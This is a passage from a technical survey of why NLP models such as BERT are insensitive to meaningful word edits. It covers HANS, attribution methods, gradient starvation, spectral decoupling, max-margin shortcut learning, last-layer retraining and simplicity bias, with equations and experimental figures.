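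The training data gave McCoy and colleagues reason to expect this. In MNLI's training set, 2,158 examples supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it. About half of the exceptions had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model could keep the first rule and handle these by learning a second one about negation.

To test the idea, they used templates to write HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs. Half of the pairs support the overlap rule or one of two narrower versions of it, and the other half contradict one of these rules. Under the first narrower rule, a premise entails any unbroken string of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". Under the second, a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

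Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost always right when the answer was entailment. When it wasn't, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test but got none of the subject–object swaps right, labelling "The lawyer called the judge" as following from "The judge called the lawyer".

The difficulty of the sentences alone doesn't explain the models' errors. Crowdworkers got 76% of a sample right, and three linguists got 97%. The crowdworkers also did about equally well whether or not the answer was entailment, whereas almost all the models' errors were on non-entailment examples. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, the models generally did very well on HANS. The exception was a model without word-order information, which still failed where order mattered. The other models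 could evidently learn the distinction, but training on MNLI had rarely required it.

HANS comes fairly close to a forecast, because McCoy and colleagues derived the cue from the training data and used it to identify a kind of edit that the models would mostly ignore. But the overlap rule doesn't explain why BERT was right in 39% of cases like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor", and never right on the swaps. In both cases, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise.

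### Tracing a prediction back to words

HANS tests a cue that researchers already suspected. Attribution methods can reveal cues that nobody suspected, because they start with the trained model and divide its prediction among the parts of its input. The most obvious way to do this is to use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one part of the input changes slightly. But this can miss a part that matters a great deal. Consider the function

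F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though raising x from 0 brought the output up to 1.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this problem by adding up the gradients along a path. The path starts at an uninformative input b, called the baseline, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x. The score of the i-th part of the input is

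IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by 2 gives a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(b), the whole change in the output. In a language model, each xᵢ is one of the numbers in the vector that represents a word, and researchers combine these numbers' scores into one score for the word.

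There is more than one reasonable way to divide credit among inputs. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, which have baselines of 0 and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. Another method, borrowed from the economics of cost sharing, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the choice between these results is somewhat subjective.

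The original argument for integrated gradients included a proof that it was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable inputs equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and give new proofs based on other sets of assumptions.

Even if the proof of uniqueness were sound, a low score for a word wouldn't guarantee that a model will ignore a change to it. In the example above, the second input gets no credit, but reducing it from 3 to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. To find out whether a model ignores a change, we have to make the change and run the model again.

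### What remains without the question

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) examined which words three question-answering models from before BERT relied on. One model answered questions about photographs and was right 61.1% of the time. It correctly answered "very" to "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", but integrated gradients suggested that it relied on only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks". The model still answered "very" when the researchers replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical", and when they asked how fast the bricks were speaking.

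Mudrakarta and colleagues then ranked words by how often they received the highest score in a question. They deleted all but the top-ranked words from every question and measured how much accuracy remained. With an empty question, the model kept 44.3% of its original accuracy, answering correctly about 27% of the time. With only the word "color" left, it kept more than half. Most of the remaining accuracy therefore came from the image and from what the model had learned about likely answers, not from "color".

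A further experiment replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently received low scores, such as "childhood", "copyrights" or "tweet". The model kept the same answer for 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. This suggests that the subject often had little influence on the answer, at least when the replacement was a noun that the model tended to disregard. The figure is not an error rate on sensible edits, because many of the new questions must have been nonsense and the model could not reject them. It always had to choose from a list of 3,000 answers.

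The second model answered questions about tables by choosing a sequence of operations, such as finding the largest value. When asked which nation had earned the most gold medals, it included an operation that took the first row. This worked only because the table listed the nations in order of gold medals. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23% on a version of the test with altered tables, including reordered rows. On average, 36.9% of the model's operations were the same as those it chose when the question was empty. The model was relying partly on the layout of the table, so searching the questions for lexical cues would have missed much of the explanation.

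Models that rely too heavily on a few words are also oversensitive to them. The researchers used high scores to help find harmless words that would change a model's answer. Adding "in not a lot of words" to the start of each question cut the image model's accuracy from 61.1% to 35.5%, while adding "answer this", whose words had low scores, cut it only to 55.7%.

The third model answered questions about passages. Mudrakarta and colleagues studied how it responded to distracting sentences of the kind that Jia and Liang had added to passages. They expected a sentence to be more misleading if it repeated the question words the model relied on. In a question about Super Bowl XXIV, for example, "Super" had a low score, and a sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" misled the model. In a test on 1,000 examples, the added sentence misled the model 37% of the time when it lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective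 from the question, and 60% of the time otherwise.

The scores therefore had some predictive value for altered passages, even though the researchers had calculated them on the originals. But they come from the trained model, so they can't predict before training which words it will rely on, and they don't explain why it relies on those words. Explaining that would require a theory of which cue a model learns to use when several are available.

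### Relying on the right words

The few words a model relies on may still be the right ones. In *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) asked whether reading-comprehension models use the information that a competent reader would consider relevant. They fine-tuned four versions of BERT and a large RoBERTa on two kinds of question.

The first kind required a comparison, such as which of two films came out earlier. Changing "earlier" to "later" reverses the answer, and most of the models performed well on the edited questions. RoBERTa's F1 score was 99.4% on the original questions and 98.9% on the edited ones. But the smallest BERT's score fell from 68.2% to 45.3%.

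The second kind of edit required working out whom a pronoun referred to. In one passage, the composer Górecki mentions an aunt in Auschwitz, and the question asks for the last name of the person who had an aunt there. The researchers added a sentence about a nephew named Mike Wazowski and changed the text so that the aunt was Wazowski's. Both names appear in the edited passage, but the correct answer changes from "Górecki" to "Wazowski". On these edits, RoBERTa's score fell from 92.0% to 70.7%, and BERT-large's fell from 86.2% to 50.8%.

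These drops suggest that the models were often not following the pronouns, but they don't show what the models were doing instead. Ray Choudhury and colleagues tried to reproduce the behaviour with a simple shortcut that selected the sentence most similar to the question and picked a name of the right type from it. The best version scored 21.5% on a set of pronoun questions, while even the smallest BERT scored about 51%. The models must have used a better strategy, or several together, but the researchers had no complete explanation of what they did.

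Attribution methods did not settle the matter because they gave conflicting results. Ray Choudhury and colleagues compared integrated gradients with occlusion, which hides one word at a time and measures how much the answer's score changes. For the comparison questions, they calculated how often each method matched the editing test by scoring the comparison word significantly higher than other words. Integrated gradients did so 86% of the time for the smallest BERT and 34% for RoBERTa. Occlusion did so 16% of the time for the smallest BERT and 67% for RoBERTa. The choice of method could therefore reverse a researcher's conclusion about which model relied more on the right word.

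Integrated gradients may be unreliable here, or the smallest BERT may have relied heavily on the comparison word but used it badly. It was exactly right on 87% of the original questions containing the common words "earlier", "first" or "older", but on only 28% of the others.

Even the larger models had learned particular words better than the idea of comparison. When the researchers reversed the questions using words that had not appeared as comparisons in the training data, RoBERTa's score fell from 98.9% to 77.2%, and the large BERT's fell from 93.1% to 68.7%. A model can therefore respond correctly when "earlier" becomes "later" but fail when less familiar words make the same change in meaning.

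## How can gradient starvation leave a predictive word unlearned?

When two words both predict the right answer, a model may learn to rely on only one of them. Gradient descent adjusts the model's weights in response to its errors. If using one word removes most of those errors, few remain from which the model can learn to use the other.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, is enough to show the effect. Suppose that a model must decide whether a hypothesis contradicts its premise. It gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in the hypothesis to get a score, f(x). A positive score means that it predicts a contradiction. Let y be 1 for contradictions and −1 for everything else. The margin, m = y f(x), is positive when the model is right, and grows with its confidence. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and training on an example changes the weight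 w of each word in it at the rate

dw/dt = y σ(−m), where σ(−m) = 1 / (1 + eᵐ).

The factor σ(−m) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. Before training, all the weights are zero, so the factor is 0.5. Suppose the model then learns a weight of 4 for "nobody", which occurred only in contradictions in the SNLI sample that Poliak and colleagues examined. For the hypothesis "Nobody is on the empty beach", the margin is already 4 and the factor has fallen to 0.018. The weight of "empty" therefore grows about 28 times more slowly than at the start, even if "empty" is an equally good sign of a contradiction.

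This can happen only if the model learns "nobody" faster than "empty". If the two words always appeared together, their weights would grow at the same rate and the model would use both. The model learns "nobody" faster if it also appears in many contradictions without "empty", or if the model represents it with larger numbers, so that a small change in its weight has a large effect on the score.

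The slowdown also applies only to examples that the model already gets right. A contradiction without "nobody" has a margin near zero, so the model can learn "empty" from it without the slowdown. If "nobody" appears in a hypothesis that isn't a contradiction, the margin is −4 and the factor is 0.982. This exception changes the weights 55 times as much as an example that follows the rule.

Exceptions also limit the weight of the cue. In the same SNLI sample, 88% of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" were contradictions. A model that used only this word would settle on a weight of about 2, since ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2. The factor would then be 0.12 on the examples that follow the rule, so the model would learn other words from those examples about four times more slowly than at the start, instead of 28 times. It would learn from the exceptions faster than at the start.

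We should therefore expect severe starvation only when a cue is almost always right. This makes the Fort Caroline error harder to explain, because BERT had trained on unanswerable questions, and whenever it confidently answered one, the loss and gradient were large.

### From frequent features to strong ones

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. They analysed a small two-class classifier with one hidden layer. Every example of one class contains a feature x₁, and a fraction q of them also contain x₂. Neither feature appears in the other class, so the presence of either one identifies the class.

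Let α and β measure how well the network has learned x₁ and x₂, and let z be the positive weight that connects them to the output. Then

dα/dt = q z σ(−z(α + β)) + (1 − q) z σ(−zα)

dβ/dt = q z σ(−z(α + β)).

The network learns about x₁ from every example, but about x₂ only from the fraction q of examples that contain it. All of these also contain x₁, so the growth of α slows the growth of β. If β starts at no more than q times α, it stays below q times α throughout training.

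Suppose that training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least p. Its probability for an example that contains only x₂ is then at most

σ(q ln(p / (1 − p))).

If x₂ appears in 10% of the examples, this limit is 72% when training stops at 99.99% and 61% when it stops at 99%. But if x₂ appears in half of the examples and training stops at 99.99%, the limit is 99%, so the theorem no longer implies that the network has learned x₂ badly.

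In that case, an edit to x₂ might still not change the model's answer. At 99.99% confidence, x₁ contributes 9.2 to the margin, and an x₂ found in half of the examples contributes at most 4.6. If an edit keeps x₁ and replaces x₂ with something that counts equally strongly towards the other class, the margin is at least 9.2 − 4.6 = 4.6, and the network keeps its answer with at least 99% confidence. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to learn the edited word, because other words may have outweighed it.

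The proof requires strong assumptions, including that examples of the two classes activate separate neurons from the start. To test the idea on a realistic network, Tachet des Combes and colleagues made photographs of dogs brighter and photographs of cats darker. A network trained on these pictures classified similarly altered test pictures perfectly, but was right on only 43.2% of unaltered ones. They concluded that brightness had starved every other feature. But brightness is also much easier to detect than the shape of a cat, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. It also doesn't show whether the network failed to learn anything about shape or learned something that brightness overrode.

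Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed a more general theory based on the strength of features. They studied a linearised network, an approximation that becomes accurate when a network is extremely wide. Its outputs on the training examples are

ŷ = Φ₀θ,

where θ contains the network's parameters and Φ₀ records how much each parameter affects the output for each example at the start of training. If Y is a diagonal matrix of the labels, singular value decomposition splits the product YΦ₀ into three parts:

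YΦ₀ = U S Vᵀ.

Each row of Vᵀ is a feature, meaning a direction in which the parameters can move. The corresponding entry of the diagonal matrix S is the feature's strength, s, and the corresponding column of U shows how much of the feature each example contains. The network's responses to the features are

z = UᵀYŷ = S Vᵀθ.

A strong feature is one for which a small change in the parameters produces a large change in the outputs. It may correspond to a single word, or combine many words or other properties of the text.

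The analysis then follows one number αᵢ for each training example. When training is complete, αᵢ equals σ(−m), the factor from the worked case. With a learning rate η and a weight-decay coefficient λ, which penalises large parameters, the row of these numbers changes according to

dα/dt = η [ln((1 − α) / α) − (1/λ) α U S² Uᵀ].

The matrix U S² Uᵀ links examples that share features, so progress on one example affects the others. The links disappear if all the features are equally strong, or if each feature belongs to only one example. Pezeshki and colleagues began with two features that each belonged to one example, mixed them slightly, and made feature 1 stronger than feature 2. They proved that in this case

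dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0,

where z₂* is the response to feature 2 at the end of training. Strengthening feature 1 makes the network respond less to feature 2, even though feature 2 is as strong as before. They define this as feature 1 starving feature 2.

The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. In a simulation with two examples, Pezeshki and colleagues kept feature 2's strength at 2 and increased feature 1's from 2 to 6. If λ = 1, their equations imply that the response to feature 1 rises from about 1.5 to 3.6, while the response to feature 2 falls from 0.21 to 0.16. In this case, a ninefold increase in s₁² reduces the response to feature 2 by only about a quarter.

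The theorem applies to a linearised network with two classes and two slightly mixed features. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that the same reasoning extends to more features and classes, and they ran their main experiments on ordinary networks. In one experiment, a network had to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. When the groups were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network relied almost entirely on horizontal position and ignored vertical position. Longer training and several standard methods for preventing overfitting did not change this.

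"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" notes that starvation could make a network excessively invariant. In the crescent example, a point could move vertically until it was quite unlike the training data, and the network would still classify it with high confidence. This is the closest the theory comes to undersensitivity in language models. To apply it to the Fort Caroline question, we would have to know which of the network's features depend on the fort's name and how strong they are.

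### A penalty on confidence

If excessive confidence in one feature prevents a network from learning others, penalising confidence should help. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a method called spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs before they become probabilities:

loss = Σ log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + (λ/2) ‖ŷ‖².

In the linearised network, the matrix that links the examples now cancels out, leaving

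dα/dt = η [ln((1 − α) / α) − α/λ].

Intuitively, a network can reduce its loss on an example either by becoming more confident in a feature it has already learned or by learning a new one. The first option adds more to the penalty because it also makes the network more confident on every other example with the old feature. In the logistic regression case with λ = 0.1, the loss on a single example is lowest at a margin of about 1.6, so increasing the weight of "nobody" beyond that point would increase the loss.

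Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label during training but usually points to the wrong label in the test. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling. However, they used the test environment to choose every method's settings, which would not be possible in practice. In the training data, colour matched the label about 85% of the time and shape only 75%, so ordinary training could be expected to favour colour even without starvation.

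The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned to use colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, it made the same wrong predictions about as often as the ordinary network, but with less confidence, so when a digit was present, its shape could override the colour. We would want the same from a language model that has learned a lexical cue, since the cue does little harm if a change elsewhere in the sentence can outweigh it.

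The other main test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to tell blond hair from dark hair, but blond men made up only 0.85% of the training data. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 40.35% with ordinary training and 83.24% with a variant of spectral decoupling, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. The researchers tuned the variant's four settings to improve performance on the worst group, so this test also favours the method.

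Both of these results are on images. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also tested spectral decoupling on text in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They used CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model must label as toxic or not. Mentions of demographic groups such as women or Muslims correlate with the label, so a model may learn to use them as a shortcut. They divided the comments into 16 subsets by label and identity mentioned, and measured accuracy on the subset where the model did worst.

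Spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 60.1% to 69.9% when group labels were used to choose the settings, and from 60.7% to 67.8% without them. The second result is more impressive because in practice we often don't know what the shortcut is. The test provides only indirect evidence on undersensitivity because it compares different comments, and a model could do better on the worst group but still not respond when someone edits a word.

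### Does the loss favour the shortcut?

Gradient starvation concerns how training proceeds, but part of the problem may lie in what training tries to achieve. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that cross-entropy gives a network no reason to represent everything in the input that is relevant to the label. In their invertible classifier, let z_s be the part of the code that determines the class scores and z_n the rest. Mutual information, written I, is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. For an input x and its label y,

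I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

The last term is the information that z_n adds once we know z_s. Suppose that two labels are equally common and that "nobody" and "empty" each predict the label perfectly. If z_s records only whether "nobody" is present, it already contains the full one bit of information about the label. "Empty" alone would also provide one bit, but it adds nothing once we know whether "nobody" is present. Minimising cross-entropy increases I(y; z_s), which is already at its maximum here.

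To test this, Jacobsen and colleagues added a single pixel to each picture of a digit, placed so that its position revealed the digit. A standard network made no errors on the training pictures but got 74% wrong when the pixel was missing. Their invertible network got 57% wrong. They then added a second classifier that tried to predict the digit from z_n, and trained the invertible network to make that classifier fail. This pushed information about the digit into z_s and reduced the error to 35%.

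The argument explains why a model might never learn a redundant word, even with unlimited training, but not why the model learns "nobody" rather than "empty", since either word would be enough. The argument is also weaker when a shortcut has exceptions, because the other words are then no longer redundant.

Puli and colleagues set out to explain this harder case, in which a model relies on an imperfect shortcut although another feature is always right. They built an artificial dataset of 1,000 training examples, each consisting of 300 numbers and labelled 1 or −1. The first number was either 10 or −10, and its sign matched the label in about 90% of the examples. The second always equalled the label, and the other 298 were random noise. A linear classifier could have labelled every example correctly using only the second number.

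The trained classifier relied heavily on the shortcut. It got every training example right, but scored below 40% on a test where the shortcut was usually wrong. Training for 50,000 passes through the data did not help, although the training loss fell to around one billionth.

Puli and colleagues blame reliance on the shortcut on a preference for large margins. When a linear classifier can get every training example right, long training moves it towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. This favours the shortcut because its values are ten times larger, so a weight of 0.1 on it affects the score as much as a weight of 1 on the reliable feature. The shortcut gets about 10% of the examples wrong, but the classifier can fit these by memorising their random noise.

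They proved that the classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the reliable feature if the exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut's values are large enough and there is enough noise to memorise. This can happen even when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples. They also proved that, with fewer weights than examples, a classifier with the same margin on every example must use only the reliable feature. A classifier that uses the shortcut tends to have larger margins on the examples that follow it than on the exceptions.

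This gives a different explanation of why spectral decoupling works. Its penalty makes the loss rise again when a margin becomes too large, which pushes all margins towards the same value. Puli and colleagues point out that their dataset violates an assumption behind the starvation theorem, but that spectral decoupling still fixes the problem. They also designed three other losses that encourage equal margins, and all three improved worst-group accuracy on CivilComments and both image datasets they tested.

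Pezeshki and colleagues had already argued in their paper that the max-margin explanation concerns margins in a network's internal representation, and that a large margin there can coexist with a small one in the input. This doesn't answer the objection about their assumptions. But the two accounts are closer than the dispute suggests. The starvation theorem describes where training ends under weight decay, and for a linear classifier on separable data, that end point approaches the max-margin solution as the weight decay gets smaller. In both accounts, training favours features that can change the model's output with small weights.

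The margin account better explains why a model ignores a word despite training on exceptions. In the simple starvation account, a confident mistake produces a large gradient, which helps the model learn what it has missed. But under the margin account, that gradient may instead lead the model to memorise incidental details of the exceptions. BERT, for example, could have learned to recognise some swapped-name questions as unanswerable by their peculiar wording, without learning to check the name against the passage.

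However, memorisation can't fully explain BERT's behaviour, because BERT also rejected most of the unanswerable evaluation questions, which it had not trained on. Puli and colleagues did not test reading comprehension, and they chose how large the shortcut's values were in their artificial data. For a real word, we would need to measure how easily the model can use it.

### Encoded but not used

A different objection, from research on networks' internal representations, is that models may have learned the neglected features after all. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took networks trained in the usual way on data containing a shortcut. They discarded each network's last layer, which combines its internal features into a prediction, and trained a new one on a small dataset where the shortcut no longer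 worked, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. If the new layer does well on examples that contradict the shortcut, the earlier layers must already have contained the information it needs.

One of their tests used pictures of land birds and waterbirds, with the background as the shortcut. They trained a network on pictures in which every bird had its usual background. When they swapped the backgrounds, the network scored only 38.4% on the worst group, but it scored 94% when they put the birds on plain grey. It could evidently recognise the birds, and had failed on the swapped pictures because the background influenced its answer more than the bird did.

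They also joined pairs of pictures, with a simple digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half, so that either half revealed the label. When the halves always agreed in training, the network scored 0% on the worst group when they disagreed. A new last layer could still recover the content of the bottom half if it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but did much less well if it showed a photograph of a car or truck. A network may therefore fail to encode a feature if the shortcut is perfect and the feature is much more complicated, a possibility closely related to simplicity bias.

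The method also worked on text with BERT. In MNLI, negation words such as "never" are a shortcut to the contradiction label, and a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7% while average accuracy stayed almost the same, at about 82%. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1%, but average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the weight a model gives to its features, not the features themselves.

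In a follow-up, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether several methods that give more weight to rare groups produce better features than ordinary training. These methods usually did much better on the worst group at first. But once the researchers had retrained the last layer of every model, none of the methods beat ordinary training by more than one or two percentage points on any of the image datasets or on the text datasets MNLI and CivilComments. Their initial advantage came mostly from learning to weight the features better.

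This suggests that a model that ignores an edited word may have represented the edit but given it too little weight. When "Fort Caroline" became "Robert Oppenheimer", BERT's internal vectors must have changed, and they may have contained enough information to show that the question no longer matched the passage. If so, a new output layer could make BERT respond to the edit. If not, the researchers would have to retrain more of the network.

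The finding is compatible with the mathematics of gradient starvation, though it conflicts with the simplest description, in which a network never learns to detect the neglected feature. In a linearised network, the features are fixed and training changes only how strongly each one affects the output. A starved feature is therefore present but has little effect on the output. The last layer of BERT is a linear classifier, so starvation can occur there as it does in the worked case.

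Pretraining also complicates the interpretation, because a language model may encode a word it learned in pretraining even if starvation prevented it from learning anything more about the word during fine-tuning. In the bird test, Izmailov and colleagues took a network that had never trained on the bird dataset, gave it a new last layer and got 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. Fine-tuning the whole network first raised this only to 92.9%, so most of the useful features had come from its earlier training on other photographs. They found that pretraining was also crucial for BERT on MNLI.

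Retraining the last layer doesn't solve the whole problem either, since BERT's worst-group accuracy on MNLI remained about seven points below its average accuracy. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data and found that it could improve worst-group accuracy but that the models remained susceptible to shortcuts. Izmailov and colleagues left open whether methods such as spectral decoupling could improve the features themselves.

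### Starvation inside a transformer

More recent work applies the idea of gradient starvation to the transformer, the architecture behind BERT and current language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or symbols. For each token, the transformer's attention mechanism scores the others and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. These weights set how much the token draws on each of the others. Zhao and Du (2026) argue in *Syntax vs. Semantics* that a common but uninformative token can take almost all of this weight early in training and so delay learning about the token that matters.

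Let s be the score of the token that matters and A its attention weight. The gradient for the score is

∂L/∂s = A (∂L/∂A − Σₖ Aₖ ∂L/∂Aₖ),

where L is the loss and the sum runs over all the tokens. If A is close to zero, the gradient is close to zero too. When one uninformative token dominates, A is roughly e⁻ᵍ, where g is the gap between the two scores. With a gap of 4, the important token gets less than 2% of the attention, and the gradient is correspondingly small.

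The number is almost the same as in the logistic regression case, but the mechanism differs. In logistic regression, the gradient is small because the model is already right, whereas here it can be small even when the model is wrong, because the model hardly attends to the word that would correct it. This form of starvation could therefore persist on examples where the shortcut fails, which would help explain why training on unanswerable questions did not fully remove BERT's undersensitivity.

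Zhao and Du tested the theory on a small transformer that learned to follow variables in artificial computer code. Early in training, attention went mainly to symbols such as "=" and ";", and the gradients for variable names were small even though the loss was high. Attention then shifted to the variables, their gradients rose sharply and accuracy improved quickly. This fits the theory's account of attention. However, the theory also predicts much larger gradients for the common symbols than for the variables, and early in training the two were about the same size.

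They also report supporting results on two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On variable-tracking tasks, a training objective designed to counter the effect improved performance more than twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) extends the term "gradient starvation" to the fine-tuning of language models. Fine-tuning usually weights every token of an answer equally, but common phrases and punctuation greatly outnumber the tokens that determine its meaning. The paper argues that the gradient from these easy tokens overwhelms the gradient from the rare, decisive ones. This is a looser use of the term, since the easy and decisive tokens are separate things to predict rather than competing clues to the same answer. The effect should fade as training continues, because the gradient from an easy token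 shrinks once the model can predict it.

Starvation can also fade in Zhao and Du's account. Their small transformer eventually learned to attend to the variables, so starvation only delayed the learning. Whether a language model still ignores a word at the end of training would then depend on how long training lasts and whether anything in the data weakens the model's attention to more common words. BERT also has many sets of attention weights, which pretraining has already shaped before fine-tuning begins. To show that this kind of starvation caused the San Mateo error, researchers would have to measure how much attention the fort's name received during fine-tuning and check whether its gradient stayed small on the questions BERT got wrong.

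## Does a bias towards simple functions make models insensitive to single words?

Gradient starvation explains how a cue that a model learns early can hold back the others, but not which cue the model will learn early. Simplicity bias implies that it will be the simplest one, but researchers use "simple" in two senses. In the first, a feature is simple if an uncomplicated boundary is enough to separate the classes, and a biased network prefers the simplest feature available. In the second, a whole function is simple if few small changes to its input alter its output, and a biased network prefers such functions. Only the second sense is directly about edits, and the two sometimes favour different functions.

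### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they knew in advance how simple each feature was. A feature is simpler if it takes fewer cuts along its range to separate the classes. In one dataset, every example has 50 numerical features, each of which determines the class on its own. The first feature lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single cut at zero separates them. For each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four cuts.

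To find out which features a trained network used, they scrambled some of them by swapping in values from randomly chosen examples, which breaks the link between those features and the class. They then measured the network's AUC, a score for how well it ranks one class above the other. Here, AUC runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for a perfect ranking.

Scrambling all the complex features left the AUC at 1.0, while scrambling the one simple feature cut it to 0.5. This held for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a GRU, a recurrent network that reads its input one item at a time. The fully connected networks also did not become less confident when the complex features were scrambled. Scrambled examples have no correct class because their features point to different classes. The test therefore shows which features the networks ignored, but not that they made mistakes.

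The networks could learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the same networks reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples. But when the simple feature was present, the networks did not use the complex ones, even when there were 249 of them.

Networks can rely on a simple feature even when complex features are more reliable. In another dataset, the simple feature could predict the class only 95% of the time, while each of the complex features, now with seven bands, could predict it every time. Fully connected networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. They classified at least 98% of the training examples correctly, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions, much like the classifier that Puli and colleagues studied.

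Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for a much wider range of datasets. They assume that the features are independent within each class. One feature, x₁, separates the classes with a single cut, and its values are always at least γ away from zero, where γ ≥ 1. No other feature separates the classes with a single cut, but at least one of them determines the class by a more complicated rule.

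The proof covers an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. Earlier work had shown that if training such a network converges, it reaches a max-margin solution, as long training does for a linear classifier. Morwani and colleagues worked out what this solution is. Up to a constant factor, the network computes

f(x) = max(0, 1 + γx₁) − max(0, 1 − γx₁).

None of the other features appears in the formula. If γ = 1, the output is 2 when x₁ = 1 and −2 when x₁ = −1, regardless of the number or values of the other features.

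The words of a sentence are not independent in this way, and BERT has many layers. Morwani and colleagues suggest the result may still matter for pretrained models, because researchers sometimes fine-tune them by training a small network on top. They also found that networks trained on real photographs, including the land birds and waterbirds that Kirichenko and colleagues used, depended on only a small part of the information in the input.

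As an example in text, suppose a question and its passage each name one of two forts, and the question is answerable only if the names match. No single cut can separate the answerable questions from the rest, because changing either name reverses whether the question is answerable. One cut is enough for a word such as "never", which usually marked an unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0. A network with this bias should therefore learn to rely on the word and neglect comparing the names.

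That forecast assumes the network starts from the raw names. A pretrained model may already have a feature that records whether two names match, in which case the comparison would also need only one cut. A feature's simplicity therefore depends on how the model represents the text, so counting cuts in the text itself could rank features wrongly.

### Simplicity as insensitivity

The second meaning comes from the study of Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return one of two values. The sensitivity of a function f at an input x, written s(f, x), is the number of bits that would change the output if we flipped them one at a time. Average sensitivity is the mean over all 2ⁿ inputs of length n:

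s(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ s(f, x).

Three functions of three bits show how it works. The first copies the first bit, the second returns the majority value, and the third, parity, indicates whether the number of ones is even.

| Function | Sensitivity at each of the eight inputs | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 1 at every input | 1 |
| Majority | 0 at 000 and 111, 2 at the other six | 1.5 |
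| Parity | 3 at every input | 3 |

For example, flipping either 1 in the input 110 changes the majority, but flipping the 0 does not. For longer inputs, a function that copies one bit still has an average sensitivity of 1, while the average sensitivity of majority grows roughly with the square root of the input length, n. Parity always has the maximum sensitivity, which is n.

Evidence for one kind of simplicity bias is not necessarily evidence for the other, because the two meanings of simplicity can rank functions in opposite orders. A majority vote over 101 bits has an average sensitivity of about 8, but a single cut can compute it by checking whether there are more than 50 ones. Checking whether two particular bits are equal has an average sensitivity of only 2, but no single cut can do it. A preference for few cuts would therefore favour the majority vote, even though its average sensitivity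 is about four times as high.

### Which language tasks need sensitive functions

In real text, most random substitutions produce nonsense, and changing a single word may be too little to change the meaning. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, adapted the definition to deal with both problems. They replace a block of one or more words with plausible alternatives that fit the rest of the sentence, and measure how much the correct output varies. If outputs run from −1 to 1, a block whose replacements reverse the label half the time has a variance of 1. Block sensitivity is the largest total that we can get by dividing the sentence into separate blocks P₁, P₂ and so on:

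bs(f, x) = max Σᵢ Var(f(X) | X matches x outside Pᵢ).

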